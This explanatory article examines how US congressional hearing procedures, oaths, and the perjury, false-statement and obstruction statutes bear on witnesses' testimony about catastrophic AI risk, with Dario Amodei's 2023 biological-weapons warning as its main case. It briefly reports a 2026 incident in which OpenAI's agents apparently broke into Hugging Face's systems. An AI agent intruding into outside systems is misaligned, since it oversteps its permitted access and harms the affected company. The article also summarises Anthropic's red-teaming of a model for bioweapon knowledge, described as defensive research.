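# How the rules of congressional testimony affect claims about AI risk

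## What happens to a claim at a congressional hearing

Congressional testimony is the spoken and written evidence that witnesses give to committees of the United States Congress. Committees hold hearings to gather information, usually for possible legislation. Witnesses include officials, academics, executives, interest groups and private citizens. Since 2023, some witnesses have discussed whether artificial intelligence could cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. A statement that it could, or that it could not, is a catastrophic-risk claim. Congress has rules for how such a claim reaches a committee, who can question it and where it ends up.

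One claim went through nearly every stage. On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI tools could already supply some of the specialist steps in making a biological weapon, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that AI would supply all the missing steps and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. The Senate Judiciary Committee printed the transcript in *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

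### Kinds of hearing and layers of rules

The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff that advises Congress, sorts hearings into four kinds. A legislative hearing gathers information for a possible law. The service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that such a hearing needs no bill and that the committee has no duty to use anything it hears. An investigative hearing usually concerns alleged wrongdoing. It tends to be more adversarial, and its witnesses are more likely to testify under oath and under subpoena, a legal order to appear. At a confirmation hearing, a Senate committee examines someone the President has nominated for office. An oversight hearing reviews how the executive branch carries out policy.

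The labels can be misleading. Amodei's hearing had "Oversight" in its title, but the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said its goal was to "lay the ground for legislation", which makes it a legislative hearing in substance. The label matters little, because each chamber applies one set of rules to every kind of hearing. The differences in how committees use oaths and subpoenas come largely from practice.

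Senate Rule XXVI and House Rules X and XI are the highest-level rules for hearings. Each committee also adopts its own rules. In the House, these may be stricter than the chamber's rules but may not conflict with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Unwritten custom covers what the written rules do not.

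The first two layers both set deadlines for a witness's written statement. The Senate requires it at least one day before the testimony. Under its rules for the 2025–2026 Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee asks for the statement and a curriculum vitae 24 hours ahead, or for the statement 48 hours ahead if the committee gave two weeks' notice of the hearing. The Senate HELP Committee (health, education, labor and pensions) asks for the statement 48 hours ahead unless its leaders find good cause to excuse the witness. Custom was the basis for the oath at Amodei's hearing, where Blumenthal cited "the custom of our Committee" just before the testimony and asked the witnesses to stand and take it.

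Enforcement is loose. A Senate committee's chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) can waive the filing deadline. In the House, a committee's breach of its own rules is ordinarily not grounds for objecting to a bill on the floor. A breach of the House's hearing rules is grounds only if a committee member objected in time and the committee mishandled the objection. Even then, the objection applies to the bill and does not remove the testimony.

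### Who gets invited

A witness can testify only if a committee invites them, and committee staff often interview candidates before the chair sends a formal letter. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains in its section on arranging witnesses that committees generally try to hear a range of views but may choose to hear only one side.

The minority witness rule limits the majority's control over the witness list. If most of a committee's minority-party members ask the chair before a hearing ends, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day of it. Both chambers have the rule, in nearly the same words. The Senate's version, in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, exempts the Appropriations Committee. The House adopted its version at the start of the 1971–1972 Congress, after the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 had turned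 an existing courtesy into a right.

The minority party rarely invokes its right under House rules to call witnesses on a separate day. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the rule as a "backstop": the two parties normally negotiate a witness list, and the right gives the majority a reason to accommodate the minority. If the minority does invoke it, the majority still keeps much of its control. The chair sets the date and place, and decides whether the witnesses sit alone or in panels and whether to swear them in. The committee can limit testimony to the announced subject and schedule more of its own witnesses for a later day. Some House committees consider the right satisfied once the chair has let the minority call a single witness.

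The rule protects a party rather than a point of view. It usually brings in a second opinion when Democrats and Republicans disagree about an issue, but in July 2023 the senators leading the subcommittee did not disagree much about AI. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and the ranking member, Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already introduced an AI bill together, and Blumenthal closed the hearing by remarking on its "bipartisan unanimity." Amodei testified alongside two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. All three warned of severe risks and asked for regulation.

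The rules allowed that panel. They would also allow a panel of three witnesses who all thought the danger imaginary, at a committee whose leaders in both parties agreed with them. The number of witnesses on one side of a question reflects whom the committee invited and is only weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

### From written statement to printed record

The senators first saw the claim in writing. Committees collect written statements in advance so that members can read them and staff can prepare questions. Blumenthal, the chair, said in his opening remarks that he had read the testimony and that "a number of you" had put the worst biological dangers two years away. He added, "It may be shorter." A blunter version of the forecast was therefore in the transcript before Amodei had taken the oath.

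All three witnesses at this hearing took the oath. Most Senate committees rarely require one at legislative hearings, according to the part of the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) on witness testimony. The Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) noted that most House committees rarely do either, though some traditionally swear in every witness. Witnesses who lie under oath can be charged with perjury, and a separate false-statements statute covers some unsworn lies to Congress.

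Amodei then gave a short oral summary of his written statement. The statement covered three groups of risks: present ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term misuse of AI in science and engineering, and the long-term possibility that autonomous systems might threaten humanity. In the summary he concentrated on the medium-term group, so people who only watched the hearing heard his biological warning at some length but little of his case on the long-term danger.

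Then the members asked questions. House rules let each committee member question each witness for five minutes. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, and Blumenthal set multiple seven-minute rounds. The record lists five of the subcommittee's eleven senators as present.

Amodei's forecast got stronger under questioning. In his opening statement he described a "substantial risk" that depended on extrapolating from current systems. When Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were within reach, Amodei described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Later, when Hawley asked for his top recommendations, he urged the senators to think of 2025 and 2026, "maybe even some chance of 2024", which was sooner than the two years he had started with. The change need not reflect bad faith, since he was speaking off the cuff and arguing for fast action. But anyone quoting the hearing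 can choose either "substantial risk" or the stronger claim, "likely".

Questions can also lead a witness to qualify a claim. Blumenthal suggested that all the witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio replied that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. On biology, though, the senators mostly asked about remedies, such as countermeasures and the qualifications the law should require of people who test AI models. These are sensible questions for legislators, but they leave the forecast largely unexamined.

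After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record, and the committee may print the answers. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for this purpose. The printed volume's contents list includes the three prepared statements but no written answers. It also includes one outside document, a *Wall Street Journal* article about contractors in Kenya who had screened violent material for ChatGPT, which Blumenthal added without objection at Hawley's request. The list has no separate entry for the six-month study with biosecurity experts on which Amodei based his warning.

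The Government Publishing Office printed the record in 2024. Committees in both chambers usually publish their hearings, though they are not strictly required to. The Senate does require a transcript or recording of a public hearing to go online within 21 business days, unless technical barriers prevent it. In the House, speakers may correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors in a transcript, so a witness cannot later edit it to soften an overstated claim.

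### The pertinence rule

No one in this sequence had to decide whether the forecast was well founded. The House's closest equivalent to a test for admitting evidence is clause 2(k)(8) of Rule XI, which makes the committee "the sole judge of the pertinence" of testimony and evidence at its hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Pertinence means relevance to the subject, so a false statement can still be pertinent.

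Other parts of clause 2 cover the content of testimony. A House committee can close a hearing if testimony would endanger national security or compromise sensitive law enforcement information, and it must consider a closed session when someone asserts that testimony may defame, degrade or incriminate a person. But the clause doesn't require anyone to find a statement reliable before admitting it. Senate committees don't have to make that finding either. Their steps are a filing deadline, a quorum (often a single senator) and sometimes an oath.

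In his opening remarks, Blumenthal praised the witnesses for "objective, fact-based views." That was one senator's opinion of statements he had read, and the committee made no finding that the views were objective or fact-based. Reassuring claims also enter the record without a test of evidence. A witness could testify, for example, that AI could never help anyone build a biological weapon.

### Four meanings of "weight"

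People often say that a claim carries weight because someone made it before Congress. This can mean at least four things, and different procedures are relevant to each.

| Meaning of "weight" | Procedures that bear on it | The hearing of 25 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability: the witness can face punishment for lying | The oath; the false-statements statute | All three witnesses took an oath |
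| Visibility of interests: listeners can see what the witness stands to gain or lose | House disclosure rules on money and roles; curricula vitae; members' questions | Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic |
| Exposure to challenge: someone has the chance and the motive to dispute the claim | Choice of witnesses; the minority witness rule; live and written questions | Three witnesses who favoured regulation; seven-minute rounds; no written answers in the contents list |
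| Permanence: people can find and quote the exact words later | Written statements; transcripts; printing and online posting | A printed volume in 2024 |

A claim made under oath may still go unchallenged at the hearing. The oath exposed Amodei to prosecution if he lied, but it did not ensure that a sceptical biologist would testify alongside him. A weak claim might be tested much harder at an unsworn hearing with a hostile panel.

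How much the hearing revealed about witnesses' interests depended heavily on one senator, Hawley. He asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei did not remember exactly and guessed a percentage in the "low double digits". Hawley then cited press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct. The investment has no bearing on whether AI can help someone make a pathogen, but it may matter to a listener deciding how far to trust an AI company's chief executive on which rules AI companies should face. The same question would be worth asking of an executive who said that no rules were necessary.

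Permanence is the easiest of the four to achieve because publication is routine and doesn't depend on a sceptical witness or an inquisitive senator. The published record also covers everything said in the room. *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing, provides each witness's written testimony alongside that record, so a reader can compare what Amodei filed with what he said aloud and with Blumenthal's two-year version of it.

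## The oath and the law against lying to Congress

Whether an AI witness testifies under oath depends mostly on which committee invited them. The Senate Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses. It did so on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified beside the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery, and again that July for Amodei's panel. In the committee's record of the May hearing, Blumenthal calls it the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI". In substance, this too was a legislative hearing, and most Senate committees rarely ask for an oath at those.

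### Which AI witnesses took an oath

Two House committees have used written rules to put witnesses under oath. In March 2023, Representative Nancy Mace cited House Oversight Committee rule 9(g) before swearing in former Google executive Eric Schmidt and three others (*Advances in AI*, 2023). In December 2025, Representative Andy Ogles cited House Homeland Security Committee rule VII(C) before swearing in four witnesses, including Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities in its models (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

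Transcripts of other committees' hearings show no oath between the chair's introductions and the first testimony. These hearings include the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where the first witness was Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND; the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), where Altman appeared again; and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Official transcripts normally note when witnesses swear an oath, so the absence of a note is good evidence, though not proof, that these witnesses didn't.

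The wording of the oath at the Judiciary subcommittee's September 2024 hearing comes from *Transcript*, an unofficial transcript by Hendrix (2024). An oath is unconfirmed for the 30 September 2026 hearing on attacks by AI agents, which the Senate Homeland Security Committee announced in *Rogue AI* (2026), but it is likely because that committee has often sworn its witnesses.

| Date | Committee | Witnesses included | Oath |
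|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | House Oversight Committee (subcommittee) | Eric Schmidt; Scott Crowder, IBM | Yes, under rule 9(g) |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee (subcommittee) | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Gary Marcus | Yes, by custom |
| 22 June 2023 | House Science Committee | Jason Matheny, RAND; Clement Delangue, Hugging Face | None in the official print |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee (subcommittee) | Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell | Yes, by custom |
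| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee (subcommittee), transcript by Hendrix | Helen Toner; William Saunders | Yes, by custom |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Brad Smith, Microsoft | None in the official print |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Jack Clark, Anthropic; Mark Beall | None in the official transcript |
| 17 December 2025 | House Homeland Security Committee (two subcommittees) | Logan Graham, Anthropic; Royal Hansen, Google | Yes, under rule VII(C) |
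| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security Committee (subcommittee) | Chris Painter, METR; Paul Ohm | Unconfirmed |

The five confirmed oaths in these nine hearings count against the common belief that AI witnesses generally testify unsworn. Because the hearings are a selection, they don't show how often witnesses at AI hearings are sworn in.

The presence of an oath also had little to do with how alarming the testimony was. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was under oath when she told senators that many people inside AI companies think success could "lead to literal human extinction". Mark Beall, of the advocacy group the AI Policy Network, was apparently not under oath when he gave the House China committee a warning about as stark, describing AI systems that could destroy electric grids and develop "incurable super viruses". Altman was more upbeat in 2025, when no oath was recorded,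 than when he testified under oath. But the lack of an oath in 2025 reflects the practice of the Commerce Committee, which heard all four witnesses that day on the same terms.

### The power to give an oath, and perjury

Federal law (2 U.S.C. § 191) lets a committee's chair swear in witnesses on any matter the committee is examining. It gives the same power to any member of either chamber, for matters before that chamber or its committees. The section does not limit oaths to investigations. Committee rules commonly leave the decision to the committee's leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service. A chair who wants AI witnesses to testify under oath can therefore usually require it.

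Once a witness has taken the oath, the federal perjury statute (18 U.S.C. § 1621) applies, and a prosecutor has to prove several things to convict under it.

- The witness took an oath before a "competent tribunal", in a setting where federal law authorises one.
- The witness stated something false that he or she did not believe.
- The statement concerned a material matter, meaning one capable of influencing the committee's work.
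- The witness acted wilfully, and not through confusion or a faulty memory.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

Courts have reversed perjury convictions over the requirement of a competent tribunal. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a union leader who had denied before a House committee that he was a Communist, because the jury could have convicted him without finding that a quorum was present when he spoke. In 1975 a federal appeals court threw out the perjury conviction of Ed Reinecke, California's former lieutenant governor, who had testified before a single senator. The law required the Judiciary Committee to publish its rule allowing a quorum of one, and it had not done so.

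Committees now set their quorums in published rules, which can be stricter for sworn testimony. The Senate Armed Services Committee ordinarily requires three members, including one from the minority, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House requires at least two members for any testimony. A defence lawyer in a perjury case would still check whether a quorum was present.

Materiality would rarely be hard to prove at an AI hearing. Blumenthal said he wanted to write laws on testing and licensing AI, so a lie about the results of a safety test could plainly influence those laws. It is much harder to prove that a witness did not believe their own statement. When Amodei guessed Google's stake in Anthropic from memory, a wrong answer would have been perjury only if he did not believe it.

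Statements about past events are the easiest to check. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified under oath in September 2024 that security gaps at the company would have let him or hundreds of colleagues steal its most advanced systems. Investigators could check that claim by examining access logs and asking his former colleagues what they remember. He also said that AI able to do most human jobs could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, a forecast that raises separate problems of proof.

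An old rule of evidence also applies to perjury before Congress. A prosecutor cannot prove a statement false with one witness's word alone, and needs either a second witness or independent evidence that supports the first. Congress dropped the rule for a newer perjury offence, but that offence covers only courts and grand juries. If a company executive swore that a model had shown no dangerous capability in any test, and one former employee said otherwise, the employee's word alone would not be enough to convict. The rule would also protect a critic who swore to having seen an alarming test result.

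### The false-statements statute

A witness who never takes an oath can still commit a crime by lying. Section 1001 of title 18 punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch. It also covers using a document that the person knows to be materially false, and concealing a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for perjury, but the two-witness rule does not apply.

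Congress has been in and out of this statute. The Supreme Court held in 1955 that an earlier version reached lies told to Congress. It overruled that decision in *Hubbard v. United States* (1995), which confined the statute to matters within executive departments and agencies. False statements to Congress then fell outside it, although a witness who lied under oath could still face a perjury charge. Congress put itself back in with the False Statements Accountability Act of 1996, but only in part. Subsection (c) limits the statute's reach in the legislative branch to two areas:

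1. "administrative matters", a phrase that includes payment claims, procurement, personnel practices and documents that a law, rule or regulation requires someone to submit to Congress;
2. "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, consistently with the chamber's rules.

Because of these limits, the statute does not cover ordinary lobbying or letters from constituents. The limits also make it unclear whether the statute covers an unsworn witness at a legislative hearing.

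### Is a legislative hearing an "investigation or review"?

The statute does not define either word, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether they cover a hearing held only to gather information for possible legislation.

The best argument that the law against lying to Congress covers hearings on possible legislation is that it applies to any "investigation or review", and "review" must mean something more than "investigation". House Rule X requires standing committees to "review and study", on a continuing basis, conditions that may call for new legislation, and it includes "future research and forecasting" in that work. A hearing on whether AI needs new laws closely fits this description. Senate Rule XXVI uses the same verbs but ties them more closely to how existing laws are working.

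The contrary argument is that Congress could have written "any hearing" and did not. If every hearing is a review, the limit gives witnesses little protection. Courts also resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, under the rule of lenity. *United States v. Pickett* (2004) gives this reading some support. A Capitol Police officer had left white powder and a joking note at a security post during the 2001 anthrax scare. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed his conviction under section 1001 because no investigation was under way when he made the statement. The case did not involve a hearing, but it shows that judges are willing to enforce the limit.

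The broader reading is probably right for most AI hearings, though a defendant would have a serious argument against it. The answer could differ between committees, depending on what each was doing.

The case for applying the law against lying to Congress is clearest for the House China committee, even though its witnesses apparently took no oath. The House gave the committee power to investigate and recommend policy, but not to handle bills. Its chair, John Moolenaar, opened the June 2025 hearing by describing what the committee had already "uncovered" about China's use of American technology. If Beall or Anthropic's Jack Clark had lied there, the lack of an oath would have given them little protection.

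It is less clear whether the false-statements law covers the Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, argued for light regulation and announced that he would soon release a bill to remove barriers to AI adoption. That looks like preparation for legislation, but a prosecutor would argue that the committee was reviewing an industry within its jurisdiction.

A chair can reduce the doubt by opening a formal inquiry. In September 2026 Senator Hawley, by then chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee, wrote to Altman about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "My investigation will probe this AI hacking incident," he wrote, along with "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", CyberScoop reported. In the letter he also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of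 AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A knowing lie in that investigation would fall within section 1001, with or without an oath, provided the investigation followed the Senate's rules.

### Are written submissions "required by rule"?

Section 1001 could also cover some of a witness's written claims under its provision on "administrative matters," even if the hearing is not a review. The claims must be in a document that a law, rule or regulation requires.

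House rules come close to requiring disclosure from nongovernmental witnesses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), which Graham completed for the December hearing, reprints the rule. Each committee must require written statements in advance "to the greatest extent practicable", and a nongovernmental witness's statement "shall include" a curriculum vitae and disclosures about certain funding and roles. In the form's own instruction, witnesses are only "asked" to disclose, but the rule takes precedence. A knowingly false answer about federal grants would be a strong candidate for prosecution.

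The Senate's filing requirement is weaker because a committee's leaders can waive it. If they did, a defendant could argue that no rule required the document.

The wording of subsection (c) raises a further difficulty. Required documents come at the end of a list that begins "administrative matters, including". On a narrow reading, they count only if they are administrative, so a form about grants would qualify but an essay arguing that AI could end civilisation, or that such fears are fantasy, would not. On a broad reading, a document counts if it is required to be filed. Prosecutors have used section 1001 against false financial disclosure forms, most prominently in the 2008 trial of Senator Ted Stevens. A jury convicted him, but a judge set the verdict aside the next year because prosecutors had withheld evidence. Financial disclosures are easy to call administrative, so such cases do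 little to settle whether subsection (c) covers policy testimony.

Answers to questions for the record are less clearly required documents, because neither chamber has a general rule compelling witnesses to supply them. Section 1001 would more naturally cover them as part of an investigation or review, if the hearing was one.

The perjury law may not cover these documents either, even when the witness took an oath at the hearing. Mace and Blumenthal both asked witnesses to swear to the testimony they were "about to give". Read literally, that wording excludes a statement filed the day before and an answer sent three weeks later. A prosecutor could argue that a witness who summarises a written statement under oath, and lets the committee print it, has adopted the whole text. Committees could remove the doubt by asking witnesses to sign their filings under penalty of perjury, which a separate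 federal law makes equivalent to an oath.

### Obstruction

Section 1505 of title 18 makes it a crime to "corruptly" influence, obstruct or impede an inquiry or investigation by either chamber or one of its committees. The offense does not require an oath, and the usual maximum prison term is again five years.

Lying to Congress can count as obstruction only because Congress changed the law. John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, was convicted over the Iran–Contra affair, in which the administration secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. An appeals court reversed his convictions in 1991, partly because it found the word "corruptly" in the obstruction statute too vague to cover lying to Congress. The 1996 act defined the word as acting with an improper purpose, which can include making a false or misleading statement or withholding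 information.

The word "misleading" could cover a technically true answer that neither perjury nor an ordinary false-statement charge would reach, but the prosecutor has to prove an improper purpose directed at the inquiry. The section also protects fewer bodies than section 1001 does. David Bowser, a congressman's former chief of staff, misled the House's ethics office. The trial judge threw out his obstruction conviction because that office is neither a chamber nor a committee. In 2020 an appeals court agreed, but it upheld his convictions under section 1001.

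### The literal-truth defence

The most important limit on what counts as perjury comes from a bankruptcy case involving the film producer Samuel Bronston. His company had sought protection from its creditors, and in 1966 a creditor's lawyer questioned him under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston said no. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston replied that "the company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

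Both answers were true. Bronston had no Swiss account when he was questioned, and his company had once had one in Zurich. He had left out his own account in Geneva, through which he had moved more than $180,000 over nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury on the theory that his second answer implied he had never had a personal Swiss account.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). The perjury statute punishes a witness who states what he does not believe, and Bronston believed what he stated. Only the inference his listener drew was false. The Court put the burden on the questioner to notice that the answer did not answer the question and to ask again.

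Suppose a senator asks an AI company's chief executive whether any of its models has ever helped a tester plan a biological attack, and the executive answers that the public version refuses such requests. If that is true, it is not perjury, even if an unreleased model gave a tester detailed help last month. The same rule protects an advocate of strict regulation. If he were asked whether his organisation has ever seen a model escape human control, he might reply that researchers have documented "deeply worrying behaviour". If true, that would not be perjury either, even if the behaviour had little to do with losing control.

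Appeals courts have applied the same defence to false statements under section 1001. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court likewise held that a similar statute about statements to banks covers false statements but not true ones that mislead. Section 1001 separately bans concealment, but an appeals court held in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) that concealment is a crime only where the person had a legal duty to disclose. A disclosure form may create a duty to disclose grants, but a witness who gives a general warning or reassurance about AI usually has no duty to volunteer contrary evidence.

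### How often prosecutors bring these cases

Prosecutions are rare. In a 2007 law review article, *The Perjury Paradox*, P.J. Meitl counted six people convicted of perjury or related charges for lying to Congress since the 1940s. The total depends on which offences are included, because prosecutors have sometimes settled for lesser ones. Elliott Abrams, a State Department official in the Iran–Contra affair, pleaded guilty in 1991 to two misdemeanours of withholding information from Congress and later received a pardon.

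Several prominent cases over statements to congressional committees have followed Meitl's count:

- **Miguel Tejada**, a baseball player, misled House committee staff in a 2005 interview about steroid use in the sport. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2009 and received probation.
- **Roger Clemens**, another baseball player, denied using steroids at a House deposition and a hearing in 2008. Prosecutors charged him with perjury, false statements and obstruction, and a jury acquitted him of everything in 2012.
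- **Michael Cohen**, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to a false statement under section 1001. He had sent two intelligence committees a written statement that misdated the end of a Moscow property project.
- **Roger Stone**, a political adviser to Trump, lied to the House Intelligence Committee about his efforts to learn of WikiLeaks' plans. A jury convicted him in 2019 of obstruction, five false statements and witness tampering. Trump commuted his sentence and then pardoned him.
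- **James Comey**, the former FBI director, faced charges in September 2025 of making a false statement and obstructing Congress in his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee five years earlier. A judge dismissed the case that November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, and the Justice Department appealed.

All five cases concerned what someone had personally done or known, not an expert's view of a technology. Cohen lied in a letter, so his case did not involve an oath at a hearing.

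The closest precedent for an industry's claims about safety is from April 1994, when the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but never charged any of them.

The low number of cases does not show that few witnesses lie, because Congress cannot bring charges itself. A committee can refer a witness to the Justice Department, but prosecutors have no duty to act on it, and the decision rests with an executive branch that may be friendly or hostile to the witness. A witness considering a false claim that overstates or understates AI risk would have reason to think prosecution unlikely, with or without an oath.

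### What the oath adds

The oath adds less legal risk than its ceremony suggests, because an unsworn witness who lies to Congress may already face up to five years in prison under section 1001 or 1505. Taking the oath makes a perjury charge possible but does not raise that maximum, and the two-witness rule makes perjury harder to prove. Prosecutors can also charge a sworn witness under section 1001.

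The oath's main legal effect is to remove the argument over whether a hearing is an "investigation or review", because perjury has no such limit. If a court read section 1001 narrowly, a spoken lie at a purely legislative hearing might not be a crime under that section, but under oath it would be perjury. Senate committees rarely ask for an oath at such hearings. They ask more often at investigative hearings, where section 1001 already applies to unsworn lies, so the oath adds less.

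The oath has two lesser effects. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" in section 1001 means the speaker knew that lying was unlawful, and a witness who has just sworn to tell the truth will struggle to deny knowing it. The sentencing guidelines, which judges consult but need not follow, also start at roughly 15 to 21 months for a first offender convicted of perjury, compared with zero to six months for an ordinary false statement.

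In May 2023, a knowing lie in Altman's oral testimony would have exposed him to a perjury charge, regardless of how a court viewed the hearing's purpose. When he testified to the Commerce Committee two years later, a prosecutor would first have had to show that senators discussing how to win an AI race with China were conducting a review. Altman committed no crime at either hearing if he sincerely believed what he told the senators, even if he was wrong.

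## Whether a forecast of catastrophe can be a false statement

A sincere forecast is not a lie, even if it turns out to be wrong. But testimony about AI risk rarely consists only of predictions. Witnesses usually also report test results and ask for legislation, and some parts of their testimony are much easier to check than others.

### Four kinds of claim

A report of an observed result describes something that has already happened, such as a model answering a test question correctly. An extrapolation extends such results to systems nobody has built yet. A personal probability is the witness's own degree of confidence. Bengio gave one in July 2023 when he told senators that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". A recommendation is advice to Congress, such as Russell's proposal at the same hearing to recall AI systems that help terrorists build biological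 weapons.

| Kind of claim | What would make it false | What would show the witness knew | What a committee could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result | The event did not happen, or happened differently | Test reports the witness had read; messages about them | The test method, the raw results and the people who ran the test |
| Extrapolation | Nobody worked out the trend, or the witness misdescribed the results behind it | A different internal projection that the witness had seen | The data points and the assumptions that extend them |
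| Personal probability | The witness holds a different view | Private statements of a different figure | The reasons for the figure; what the witness has said elsewhere |
| Recommendation | The witness does not favour the policy, or misstates a fact to support it | Private lobbying against the same policy | Lobbying records and the supporting facts |

Extrapolations are hard to classify because they contain factual claims. A witness who says a trend points to danger in 2026 implies that the trend exists and that someone has examined it. If neither is true, the witness has misstated the present, whatever happens in 2026. But a prediction based on a real trend that someone has examined can turn out completely wrong without ever having been a false statement.

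A committee can do little with a bare probability. Bengio referred to "my calculations", but in his answer he didn't give the chance of a rogue AI either with or without regulation. His words would fit a fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, or from one in a million to one in a hundred million, and the two would justify very different laws. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Russell, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

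### When a professed belief is false

The perjury statute requires a statement that the witness "does not believe to be true". "I believe that X" is a statement about the speaker's own mind, so whether it is true depends on whether the speaker believes X, even if X is absurd or later happens. A bare prediction without "I believe" works in much the same way. Because the event has not happened yet, a prosecutor could challenge only the belief the witness conveyed or the facts offered in support. A witness who invents a probability on the spot has not committed perjury if he believes it as he speaks.

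The false-statements statute, section 1001, applies less clearly to opinions. One appeals court has described a false statement under it as one containing "factual misrepresentations", so a prosecutor would have to show that the witness misrepresented his own view or its basis. Knowledge is a little easier to prove, because courts also treat a speaker who deliberately avoided learning the truth as having known it. That could cover an executive who refuses to read the results of a failed safety test and then tells a committee that the model passed. It is much less useful against a forecast, because the predicted events have not happened and the witness has no report of them to avoid.

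Vague questions also protect witnesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), an answer to a fundamentally ambiguous question cannot support a conviction, though courts do not excuse every answer to a slightly unclear one. An answer to "Is AI dangerous?" would therefore be a poor basis for a prosecution. Under securities law, too, the first question is whether the speaker held the opinion he expressed.

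At the tobacco hearing of April 1994, Representative Ron Wyden asked the chief executives in turn whether they believed nicotine was not addictive. "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes," replied William Campbell of Philip Morris, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*. Wyden's use of the word "believe" gave the witnesses a safer answer than a flat denial. In his opening statement, Campbell had said outright that smoking is not addictive and that his company does not add nicotine to its cigarettes, according to the transcript published as Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. The claim about adding nicotine is a factual one that investigators could check at a factory.

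Leaked documents soon suggested that top executives at another of the companies, Brown & Williamson, and at its parent company had known by the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive. The apparent contradiction set off a criminal investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*. Representative Marty Meehan sent the Justice Department a long memo naming proposed targets. A task force of prosecutors and FBI agents considered perjury charges but decided against them because of "the difficulty of prosecuting anyone for their 'belief'", as PBS reported. It turned to conspiracy instead. When the Justice Department filed a civil suit against the industry in September 1999, it had no criminal investigations of the industry pending.

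The documents were damaging, but they concerned what executives had known three decades earlier. A prosecutor had to prove what Thomas Sandefur, who ran Brown & Williamson in 1994, believed when he testified. Sandefur could have said he had never seen the old research or disagreed with it. A forecast about AI would be even harder to prosecute. In 1994, scientists could already study whether nicotine was addictive, but no study in 2023 could settle what AI would be able to do in 2026.

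### Amodei's biology warning, claim by claim

Amodei's sworn warning of July 2023 contained all four kinds of claim. He reported an observed result, that existing tools gave partial, unreliable help, and extrapolated from it to systems that could fill in every gap within two to three years. "Substantial risk" is a probability without a number. He also recommended mandatory safety tests and tighter control of chips and AI models.

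Amodei's claim about the observed result was cautious enough to be hard to prove false. It would have been false if the testers had never obtained useful help with a hard step. It would have been misleading if a search engine had supplied the same help, because Amodei said some steps involve knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks".

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the hearing, describes the work. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who used a version of the model without the public product's safety monitoring. The model sometimes produced detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas they studied. The company judged that the added danger was "likely small today" but growing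 relatively fast. It still wanted to run more experiments, including one to measure how the model compared with a search engine.

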